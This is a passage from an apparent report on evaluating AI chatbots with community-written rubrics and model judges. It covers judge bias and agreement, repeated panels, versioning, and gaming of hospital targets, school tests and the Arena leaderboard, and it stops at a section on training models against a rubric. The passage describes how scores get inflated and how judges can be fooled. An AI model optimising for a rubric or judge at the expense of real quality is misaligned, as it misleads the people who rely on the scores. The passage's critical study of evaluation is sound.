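The announcement reports a review of the questions and criteria but no test of the judge against the experts' own grading. Such a test would be easy to run, since the experts had already written ideal answers. They could grade a few hundred real answers by hand, and the company could publish how often the judge agreed with them.

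### Scores and outcomes in use

All of these projects make a good case that their questions or criteria are relevant, since they cover things that people care about and that general benchmarks tend to miss. There is less evidence for validity, and it covers different steps in each project.

| Project | What the researchers or company checked | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Samiksha pilot | Model judges against data workers | Whether the data workers were right about medicine |
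| Object rubrics | Rubrics against participants' views; a model judge against a researcher | Whether the rubrics match people's views of new images |
| Journalism cookbook | Models' answers against reporters' own classifications | Tasks that have no answer key |
| IndQA | Questions and criteria, through peer review | Whether the judge grades as the experts would |

Most of these projects would probably count as giving evidence of validity by the loose standard in the review of 445 benchmarks. More usefully, the Samiksha pilot and the study of object rubrics also reported results unfavorable to their own model judges. Without those results, a reader might have assumed that involving a community was enough to make the scores trustworthy.

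None of the checks in the table compares scores with what happened to people who used the systems. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Samiksha shows locally grounded evaluation "produces better outcomes", but it supports this with examples of better answers, and a patient who gets an excellent answer may still not go to the clinic.

Hamna and colleagues report from their interviews for Samiksha that one group's chatbot never caught on with health workers, who found it easier to ask a colleague or search Google. A high score for its answers wouldn't have predicted that. Another group found that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. A single conciseness score can't be right for both, so an evaluation would need a separate score for each kind of user.

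A health organisation could test the link between scores and outcomes with a design like the Ugandan one. It could assign clinics by lottery to one of two chatbots with clearly different scores on a community's rubric. After a few months, staff who didn't know the scores could check whether patients had understood the advice and followed up on referrals. If patients with the higher-scoring chatbot did no better, the clinics would have no reason to expect better health from a higher score, though the rubric might still measure something patients value, such as courtesy.

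## Repeat measurements: another panel, another judge, a later year

Assigning clinics to chatbots by score would be pointless if the scores changed whenever someone repeated the evaluation with another panel or judge, or a year later. Researchers have studied the effect of changing the judge far more than the effect of changing the panel or repeating the evaluation later.

### Two juries, one process

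Nobody seems to have asked two panels from the same community to write criteria for an AI system independently. The closest thing to a test comes from van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. They ran two citizens' juries, which are small groups, chosen to resemble the population, that hear expert witnesses and deliberate before voting. Eighteen people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days with the same facilitators, materials and presentations. For each of four uses of AI, they chose between three systems:

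- System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing.

The juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose C. The juries differed on recruitment.

| Votes on recruitment | System A | System B | System C |
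|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coventry | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The Coventry result alone would have suggested that the public clearly favoured B. If all 36 jurors had voted independently and the two cities had the same views, a difference this large between their votes would happen about 2% of the time. Across four votes, the chance of at least one such difference is about 8%, so it could still be luck. But jurors who deliberate together don't vote independently. One persuasive juror can sway a whole panel, which is a good reason to run a second one.

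The jurors were also choosing between options that the organisers had written. Panels that start with a blank page have more room to differ.

### How much depends on who attends

*Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) collected rubrics for AI classroom tools from 55 American mathematics educators. The rubrics contained 211 criteria, which the researchers sorted into 18 themes. The most common theme appeared in only 27 of the 55 rubrics. The last column shows the chance that nobody would have raised a given theme if a school district had invited just ten of these educators, chosen at random.

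| Theme | Teachers who raised it, out of 55 | Chance that ten teachers would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 27 | Under 0.1% |
| Engagement and motivation | 12 | 7% |
| Teachers' control over the tool | 8 | 18% |
| Privacy | 1 | 82% |

A panel of ten would therefore be fairly reliable on the main themes but unreliable on the rest. Separate panels would probably differ more than this, because these teachers had compared notes, and the organisers had shown them patterns in the group's criteria before they wrote their rubrics.

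Demszky and colleagues think privacy came up only once because teachers assumed their districts had already dealt with it. So a panel can leave something out because everyone takes it for granted, and a developer who trains on the rubric won't know that.

Larger groups have a similar problem near the cutoff. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 Americans proposed and voted on principles for training a chatbot. The researchers moderated the 1,127 proposals, leaving 275. They then calculated the share of each of two opinion groups that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares to get its score. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the developer Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cutoff at 0.723, close to the median score of 0.70.

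A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included, while one with 84% support scores 0.71 and is not. Each statement received at most about 140 votes on average, so another sample of Americans could easily have shifted its support by more than two points. Huang and colleagues ran the process once, but they published the votes, so anyone could split the participants into random halves and count how many of the 95 ideas each half would have chosen. That would test the voting but not the writing of the statements, because both halves chose from the same ones.

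Different lists might still lead to similar scores. In *CoVal*, OpenAI's Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries write and rate criteria for answers to contested questions. Later, 685 of them and 297 newcomers ranked new answers to some of the same questions. In both groups, people preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The rubrics therefore predicted both groups' preferences about equally well, though not very accurately.

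The researchers also cut the rubrics from about 15 criteria per question to about four. About 90% of the time, the short and long versions still agreed on which of two answers was better. This is weaker evidence than a second panel would give, since the short rubrics came from the long ones.

### The missing experiment

Duplicate panels are feasible. Hendriks (2005) describes German "planning cells" in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, a method from the early 1970s that runs several citizen panels at the same time. In 2008 CNS-ASU, a research centre at Arizona State University, and its partners held a forum on nanotechnology with 74 people at six sites, who all received the same 61-page briefing. According to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), some organisers of citizens' assemblies already select a full duplicate panel as substitutes and pay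 its members to attend the first day. Yet *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) calls it "still quite unexplored" whether panels reach the decisions the whole population would want.

A test for AI criteria could work like this:

1. Draw four panels by lottery from the same pool of patients.
2. Give them the same briefing, and rotate the facilitators.
3. Have each panel write and weight a rubric without seeing the others.
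4. Ask people who don't know which panel wrote what to match the criteria by meaning.
5. Use all four rubrics to score the same saved answers from several chatbots.

If the lists differed but produced the same ranking of chatbots, the clinic could choose a chatbot without worrying much about who had attended. It should be more careful about telling a developer what to fix, because that advice depends on the individual criteria. If the rankings differed too, the clinic should publish the range of scores instead of one number.

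### Changing the judge

*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even a single model judge's scores for the same material varied between runs, and were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Averaging several runs reduces random variation but doesn't help if the judge responds consistently to something irrelevant. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey, the Collective Intelligence Project's founding engineer, measured several such effects.

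| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Which of two answers came second | Eight models together chose the second about 61% of the time |
| Order of the criteria | Average scores for clarity fell by about 3.5% when it came last |
| Number of criteria judged together | One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity alone, but 4 alongside other criteria |
| Numbers or letters | The same text averaged 1.68 for sexism on a 1–5 scale and 3.17 on an A–E scale |
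| An instruction to avoid position bias | With one style of label, the preference for the second answer grew by over 5 points |

Padolsey tested models from around 2025, so current judges may do better. Weval rates each answer separately, so it avoids the position effect. The effect of changing the scale is more worrying, because a community could easily think the choice between numbers and letters is only formatting.

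Researchers often compare two judges using *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts their agreement for what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each decide 100 times whether an answer meets a criterion.

| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Judge A: not met | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree 54 + 24 = 78 times. But A says "met" 60% of the time and B 70%, so if their decisions were unrelated, they would both say "met" 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and both say "not met" 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3). Chance alone would give 54% agreement, so

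kappa = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52.

The judges' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. The table also shows that a chatbot's score can change with the judge. With equal weights, the same answers score 60% with judge A and 70% with judge B.

These invented figures are close to real ones. *Autorubric* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on 2,793 decisions about the output of three AI systems. The two judges agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system but only 0.40 for the strongest. Part of that gap may arise because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Still, a clinic will usually be choosing between good chatbots, and judges seem to disagree most about those.

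As with the image rubrics, a poor judge can still have high raw agreement. For AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback on pupils' faulty computer programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but under 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90 of 100 pieces of feedback were correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 89% of the time, but its kappa would be only about 0.25.

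### Do clearer rubrics and more judges help?

Clarifying a rubric can make model judges agree more with each other but no more with humans. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found this with five model judges, after an editing model split the rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and reworded parts on which the judges disagreed. The new wording probably led the judges to a shared interpretation that differed from what people had in mind. A community should therefore check a reworded criterion against its own members' ratings.

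Adding judges has the same limitation. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian) notes that judges' errors are often related, so a majority vote can be both confident and wrong. In Samiksha's pilot, the two model judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people.

Simpler scoring may help more. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, even weak judges can reveal the true ranking with yes-or-no scoring, but that judges' scores alone are not enough when there are three or more levels. Weval's five-level scale lets a judge give credit for a partly respectful answer, but splitting "respectful" into several yes-or-no criteria might give a more dependable ranking.

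### Mistakes and real disagreement

Low agreement between human raters can mean that a criterion is unclear. In Johnson and colleagues' study of cultural images, one criterion was that a guide cane "must have sections that are a white color". One rater took this to mean at least two white sections, but any white section was supposed to be enough. Rewording the criterion would fix that.

It wouldn't fix a conflict that Hitzig and colleagues found over a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Both requests are clear, but no answer can fully satisfy both.

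Some evaluation methods treat these two problems alike. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, revises or removes criteria on which two raters often disagree. That's reasonable when the question is whether a spreadsheet contains a particular figure, but a community that applied the same rule to criteria about respect could delete the values its members care about most. Majority votes can also hide disagreement. *PARIKSHA*, by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, had three people compare each pair of answers in Indian languages and used the majority's choice. With only three raters, a consistent minority view is hard to tell from one rater's carelessness.

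Asking people twice helps separate real disagreement from unreliable ratings. Suppose 12 of 20 patients find an answer respectful and eight don't, and the clinic shows them the same answer a month later. If mostly the same eight object, the disagreement is real, and the clinic should publish separate scores or let users choose the chatbot's manner. If different people object each time, the criterion is probably vague or the raters aren't paying attention. Watts and colleagues used a related check, repeating some comparisons with the answers in reverse order. They also asked raters to explain their choices aloud, which could show whether a dissenter had misread an answer or wanted something different.

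### Have people's views changed?

In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project ran six rounds of its Global Dialogues, a series of online deliberations about AI, with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. The project's review of the year gives results as snapshots. For example, it reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives. The project planned to start following the same people over time only in 2026.

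Unless the same people take part in each round, it's hard to tell whether opinions changed or only the sample did. With about 1,700 people per round, two rounds could differ by three points through chance alone, even if the mix of countries stayed the same. A steady average can also hide changes of opinion. If 58% agree in both years, a fifth of the participants might have switched from yes to no while another fifth switched the other way, and a rubric based on the average would still look stable.

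Evaluations also change between rounds. Watts and colleagues used 30 prompts per Indian language in their pilot in early 2024, most of them generic questions translated from English. The next round used 20 prompts that local workers had written in their own languages, and added health and finance. This probably made the test more relevant, but it also means that a change in the ratings of the models tested in both rounds wouldn't show that they had improved. The ratings also came from comparisons between models, so they partly depended on which other models were included.

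### Telling the changes apart

A clinic can separate these changes with *anchor items*, questions or saved answers that stay the same across versions of an evaluation. Civic indicator projects could rarely do this when an agency redefined a statistic. Suppose the clinic's published score rises from 0.65 to 0.70 in a year when the platform replaces the judge, the patients revise the rubric and the developer updates the chatbot. The clinic has kept the first year's answers, so it can change one thing at a time.

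| Chatbot's answers | Rubric | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 1 | Old | 0.65 |
| Year 1 | Year 1 | New | 0.71 |
| Year 1 | Year 2 | New | 0.62 |
| Year 2 | Year 2 | New | 0.70 |

The new judge raised the score by 0.06 and the stricter rubric lowered it by 0.09. The chatbot improved by 0.08, more than the published rise of 0.05. Making the changes in another order could give slightly different amounts, so the clinic shouldn't give much weight to small differences.

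Saved answers are also harder to game than repeated questions, because a developer can train a chatbot on known questions but can't alter last year's answers. The clinic can use saved answers to track its patients' views too. If the same patients rate an old answer lower than they did a year ago, their standards have probably changed.

Repeat measurements depend on *versioning*, which means numbering and dating each version of the rubric and recording the judge, its instructions and its settings. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that prompt wording, the randomness setting and even the numbering style can substantially change results. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a difference in results is real or caused by a change in the setup.

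### The Participation Ledger

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a ledger that links each person's contribution to the changes it led to and to a test that anyone can repeat. In one example, people at a planning workshop notice that an image generator leaves out wheelchair-accessible paths along a waterfront. The ledger stores their prompt, their reasons, and the terms on which others may use them. The developers fix the problem, and the complaint becomes a fixed set of prompts with a rubric, which version 1 of the model passes.

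When version 2 fails the same test, a representative of the community can issue a "voucher" that pauses the image generator until the developers have fixed it again. The participants who contributed the test receive credit, which an organisation could turn into payment. Vouchers give a community more control than a published score does, but only if the organisation using the system has agreed to honour them.

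The ledger is still a proposal. Mushkani checked that a computer could store and validate the records, but hadn't tried the system in a working public service. The need for it seems real, though. Mushkani reviewed the public documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one project's documents specified payment terms, and none fully traced participants' contributions to particular changes.

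If a model judge applied the rubric and its owner later withdraws that model, nobody can rerun the test exactly, even with the same questions. A community could avoid this by using a judge it can download and keep, or by having people rate a sample of the answers each time.

The ledger also lets contributors withdraw their consent, which can leave a gap in the record. A patient might no longer want the clinic to use a question based on her illness. If the clinic has kept separate scores for each question, it can remove hers and recalculate the earlier years.

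### The right to change the rubric

A fixed test makes it harder for a company or an official to weaken a promise without anyone noticing, but it also ties people to what they wanted when they wrote the test. If patients now find "madam" cold, a chatbot that stops using it will fail the old test even though it is doing what they want.

The clinic could let only patients change the criteria, on a date announced in advance, and then publish scores under both the old and new rubrics for a year. Patients could still change anything, and outsiders could see whether the chatbot had improved or the criteria had changed. This would cost more and be harder to explain than publishing a single score.

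If a new panel writes the revision, the clinic may think its patients have changed their minds when it has only invited different patients. It can check by asking last year's panel to vote on the new criteria too. If the earlier members also want to drop "madam", opinion has probably shifted. If only the new members do, the clinic should consult more patients before it changes the rubric.

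## Observed gaming: public service targets and AI leaderboards

A rubric that stays the same for years makes scores easier to compare, but it also gives developers years to learn how to score well on it. Civic indicators show little about this because hardly anyone's job or income depended on them. Public scores did have consequences for hospital managers in England and school staff in the United States, and AI companies now compete on a leaderboard where the public votes.

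### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began giving each public health care organisation a yearly star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one published score. Managers of organisations that did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

The reported results improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost none of their waiting patients had waited over a year for a planned admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. This comparison suggests that the ratings changed the reported figures, but it can't show whether those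 figures were accurate.

Bevan and Hood gathered evidence from several kinds of checks.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| The pattern of ambulance response times | A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some times to under the eight-minute target |
| A survey of emergency patients, 2004/05 | 77% said they had spent less than four hours there, while hospitals reported 96% |
| Spot checks of waiting lists | Deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 organisations |
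| Records of harm to patients | One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their vision |

The ambulance check needed only the services' own response times. The number of calls answered in each successive minute should fall fairly smoothly, but some services had a spike at eight minutes. Staff had apparently recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as answered within eight.

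Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the survey is imperfect. But the share who reported a stay under four hours also rose, from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% two years later. Waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the hospitals reported. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who says there is "no doubt" that the system worked in England and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

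That can be true even if the eye patients were harmed as a result. They had already had a first appointment, so their delays didn't count against the hospital. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect, which did serious harm in this case.

Nobody systematically audited the data, so Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the overall improvement was genuine. They suspect the government preferred not to check, because evidence of gaming would have undermined its claims of success.

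### Giving American pupils the old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, found a direct way to separate learning from preparation for a particular test. A large, poor urban school district had used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

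The table gives the mathematics score of the median school in grade equivalents, where each tenth is one month of school. A score of 3.7 was average for the time of year.

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first official use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, official | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

According to the official scores, mathematics performance had fully recovered, but on the old test pupils scored about four months lower than pupils had in 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the old test's outdated national averages, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months.

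Lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably wasn't the problem. To check, the researchers gave another group of pupils a second version of the new test, with the same format but different questions. These pupils scored 4.8 in mathematics, against 4.9 on the official version. The schools' ethnic mix had also hardly changed on average. The evidence is weaker for reading, where scores on the old test had fallen by about as much but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990.

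Pupils did almost as well on the second version's unfamiliar questions as on the official ones, so a secret set of questions in the same format would not have exposed the problem. Only a different test of the same subject revealed it. Similarly, if the clinic holds back 20 of its 40 prompts, it can find out whether the developer trained the chatbot on the other 20, but a chatbot that has learned what the rubric and its judge reward will do equally well on both halves. Held-back prompts therefore can't replace patients' own ratings of real conversations.

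Replacing the test didn't help for long either. Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, partly because the new test had harder norms. Much of the recovery came in the second year.

Later studies suggest that the district wasn't unusual. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that since 2009, two-year trends on state tests have exceeded those on a national test, which has low stakes for schools, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. The excess is small, but it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation if it continued for ten years. Some of it may be real learning, because state tests can cover material that the national test doesn't.

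The national test is also a noisy check. About half of the variation between states in its two-year trends was error, so it can show average inflation across many states, but not reliably in any one state. Twenty patients rating a few conversations would give the clinic an even noisier check.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that score levels on high-stakes tests closely track those on other tests, and drew a more favourable conclusion. But levels can match even when the gains are false. If coaching adds ten points to every school's score, the best schools still rank highest, although no pupil has learned more. Similarly, a gamed rubric might still help a hospital choose between chatbots, but only if all the developers game it about equally, and its scores might greatly exaggerate how much the chatbots have improved.

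### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is the closest thing AI has to a score set by the public. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Nobody writes down any criteria, so a high score shows that voters liked a model's answers but not why they did.

Counting wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

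chance that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A has a strength of 6, B of 2 and C of 1, A should beat B 75% of the time and B should beat C 67% of the time. The formula also predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two. The published scores put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead about 51%.

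The method needs the votes to be a fair sample of how each model performs, and the mix of questions to stay much the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about two million contests involving 243 public models, argues that Arena met neither condition. For example, the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but left the contests early would have got little credit for that skill. Some 205 of the models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

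Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this affiliation, which gave them data that outsiders couldn't get but also an interest in the outcome. Arena's operators had an interest too when they replied, so the most useful findings are the ones that both sides accept.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names and publishes scores only for models that are later released. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. They identified the models mainly by asking each one who had made it, so the counts are approximate.

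A developer that tests several versions and publishes only the best score can get a higher score through luck, even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. That's right, but a developer can still benefit from the chance difference by publishing only the higher score.

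How much this helps depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of about three private versions at a time. In this example, the limit would remove more than half of a developer's gain from testing 27.

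The two sides disagree widely about how large the real gain is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena points out that the researchers chose how much the simulated versions varied. It puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

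Arena is probably right about luck, but new votes don't remove the advantage of picking the version that best suits Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, although the margins of error overlapped here too. Arena thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That's reasonable if the voters want what other users need, but they seem to be an unusual group. They lean towards software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Other groups, such as a clinic's patients, might well prefer a version that lost.

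Limiting submissions also works only if developers can't run the test themselves. With a public Weval blueprint, a developer can score thousands of versions of a model on its own computers and submit one.

### Learning from the voters' questions

Arena gives developers data as well as a score. A company that runs its own model receives every question that visitors put to it, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected to the claim that open models had received under 9% and put the figure at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define open models differently. The lower one covers only fully open-source models, and adding models whose trained weights anyone can download brings Singh and colleagues' own estimate to 38.6%.

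Some of the questions people submit to Arena each day repeat earlier ones, which should make it easier to train for than if every question were new. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other material to measure how useful the Arena data were. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, where an AI judge compared their answers with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

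| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. Like the school study, theirs compares a test that the training targeted with one that it didn't, but the comparison is less convincing. The two school tests covered the same subject, whereas MMLU measures something quite different from answering open questions. A model could become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. A better check would have used open questions from people who don't visit Arena.

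Arena also objects that ArenaHard isn't the real leaderboard, because no people vote on it. Singh and colleagues note that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that figure comes from ordinary models, and the correlation may weaken once a developer trains on similar questions. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise a score on Arena-like questions, but not how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard or whether any company trained its models this way.

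### Llama 4 and the rules since

The Llama 4 case is clearer. The Decoder reports that, after users complained, Meta acknowledged it had entered a version optimised for the leaderboard. The ordinary version, Maverick, did much worse when Meta submitted it. The same public judged both versions by the same method, so the test is unlikely to explain the difference. People who relied on the original score would have expected a better-liked chatbot than the one they could get.

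Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is unusually direct evidence, because outsiders can rarely tell what a company intended.

Arena has since changed some of its rules, but not the main one that Singh and colleagues objected to. The right-hand column comes from Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

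| What Singh and colleagues wanted | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private ones | Developers see private scores first and can withdraw unreleased models |
| A strict limit on private versions | No fixed limit, as long as Arena has capacity |
| A complete list of retired models | Arena keeps a public list |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |

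A model that was tested privately now has a preliminary score until it has collected enough new votes after its release, which deals with lucky scores. Arena also addresses the Llama 4 problem directly. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

Neither rule stops a developer from testing many versions and releasing the one Arena's voters like best. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so private testing is valuable even to a developer that never publishes the score.

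### Who pays for the tests

Arena depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts for the research group Epoch AI. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

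This documents a serious conflict of interest but doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. Branford and Kraft go too far in saying that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Most of their article argues, on philosophical grounds, that benchmarks help powerful companies and oppress smaller laboratories and marginalised users. They concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

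Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic explanation of why good tests are scarce. Suppose a new set of questions would cost $100,000 to write and save buyers $300,000 in bad purchases, but the organisation that writes it can recover only $75,000. It won't write the questions, even though the savings would exceed the cost. In their model, this follows from assuming that producers can't recover the full value of their work. The assumption is plausible, but they don't measure how much value producers lose.

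They also argue that tests get more expensive to replace as models improve, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. Their evidence is data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, an expert-labour platform that could benefit if buyers believed experts were scarce. High pay for experts doesn't show that the tests they write are valid.

Community-written tests may partly escape this problem. A patient can write a new question about how to reschedule a missed appointment without the expertise of a prize-winning mathematician. A test can't rank chatbots if they all pass it, but patients may have wanted them all to pass. The clinic can keep using the test to make sure that new versions still pass, provided it has checked that the chatbots really improved.

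Outside funding is still a risk. A clinic that takes a developer's money to run its tests should publish the contract, including the terms on who can see the questions and whether the developer can delay the results. An independent funder would be better, though it might also want to report rising scores.

### One ranking or many results

A single score concentrates the pressure on developers and hides what they neglect. In England, a hospital could earn three stars even if one of its clinical services was scandalously poor. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

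Speech technology has a similar problem. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) criticise leaderboards that rank systems by the average share of words they get wrong. Many people who stutter want to decide whether a transcript keeps their repetitions and pauses. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, have said they prefer a cleaned-up version. A transcript that is accurate for one user may therefore be wrong for another, and an average can't show which users a system serves well.

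Teleki and colleagues propose pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which the people affected decide what counts as success. They also propose letting people explore how a system responds to different voices, instead of just reading a number. They haven't tested whether such evaluations are harder to game. Such evaluations probably are if the groups want different things, since a developer can't satisfy them all with one trick. But if every local test rewards polite, confident answers, a developer could raise all the scores by training for those qualities.

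Separate tests also have less influence. A large company may ignore one clinic's results but not a national ranking that hospitals use to choose suppliers. Publishing several scores doesn't stop a newspaper or a purchasing office from averaging them. The clinic could instead publish a minimum score for each criterion and refuse any chatbot that fails to meet them all. High marks for clarity then couldn't make up for leaking medical records, though developers might still aim to only just pass each minimum, as English ambulance services seem to have done with their target.

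### What to keep secret

Questions are hard to keep secret once a test begins. To test a company's chatbot, the clinic usually has to send its questions to the company's servers, where the company can record them. The clinic could forbid this in the contract but would have trouble checking. It is safer to assume that the company has seen any question that has been used once.

Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the rules in advance but revealing the details only afterwards. They compare this to a lottery, where people can know how the draw works without knowing the numbers. The clinic's patients could write 200 questions, and every three months staff could draw 50 at random and publish them with the answers after scoring. The developer would know which topics might come up but couldn't prepare for particular questions. The questions would run out after a year, and the patients would have to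 write more.

Keeping everything secret would protect the questions for longer, but it would also hide mistakes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each question with the models' answers and scores, because a total score can't show that a question is faulty or that a test measures the wrong thing. Its authors built an archive of more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 questions to show that this is practical. They think evaluators can manage the risk that developers train on published material. But the archive draws on widely used benchmarks, many of them already public, so it doesn't show that a secret test would remain useful after publication.

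The patients' dispute may be easier to settle, because the clinic can publish the criteria and still keep the questions secret until after the test. Patients can't contest a rule about blame or formal address if they can't see it, so the clinic should publish the whole rubric, including the weights and the instructions to the judge. Some faults, such as a set written entirely in English, only show up in the questions, so a changing group of patients should review them in confidence before the test.

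PeerBench, an open-source testing platform, uses a similar arrangement. Reviewers privately see a small random sample of the live tests, and everyone can see the tests once the platform retires them. However, reviewers gain influence when their ratings match the consensus. This may catch careless reviewers, but it could also penalise the only reviewer who recognises an insult. A community platform would need a way to hear her reasons before giving her ratings less weight.

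Even without seeing the patients' questions, the developer can use the published rubric to train its chatbot. It can write thousands of its own questions, score the answers against the rubric and train on the results.

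## Training experiments: optimizing a model against a rubric

Training a model on a published rubric breaks no rule, and it can be cheap. *Autorubric* reports model judge fees of about $12 for 50 training steps on a small model. At least two research teams have already trained models on the criteria from HealthBench, a public test of medical chatbots. It has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one.

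### One training step

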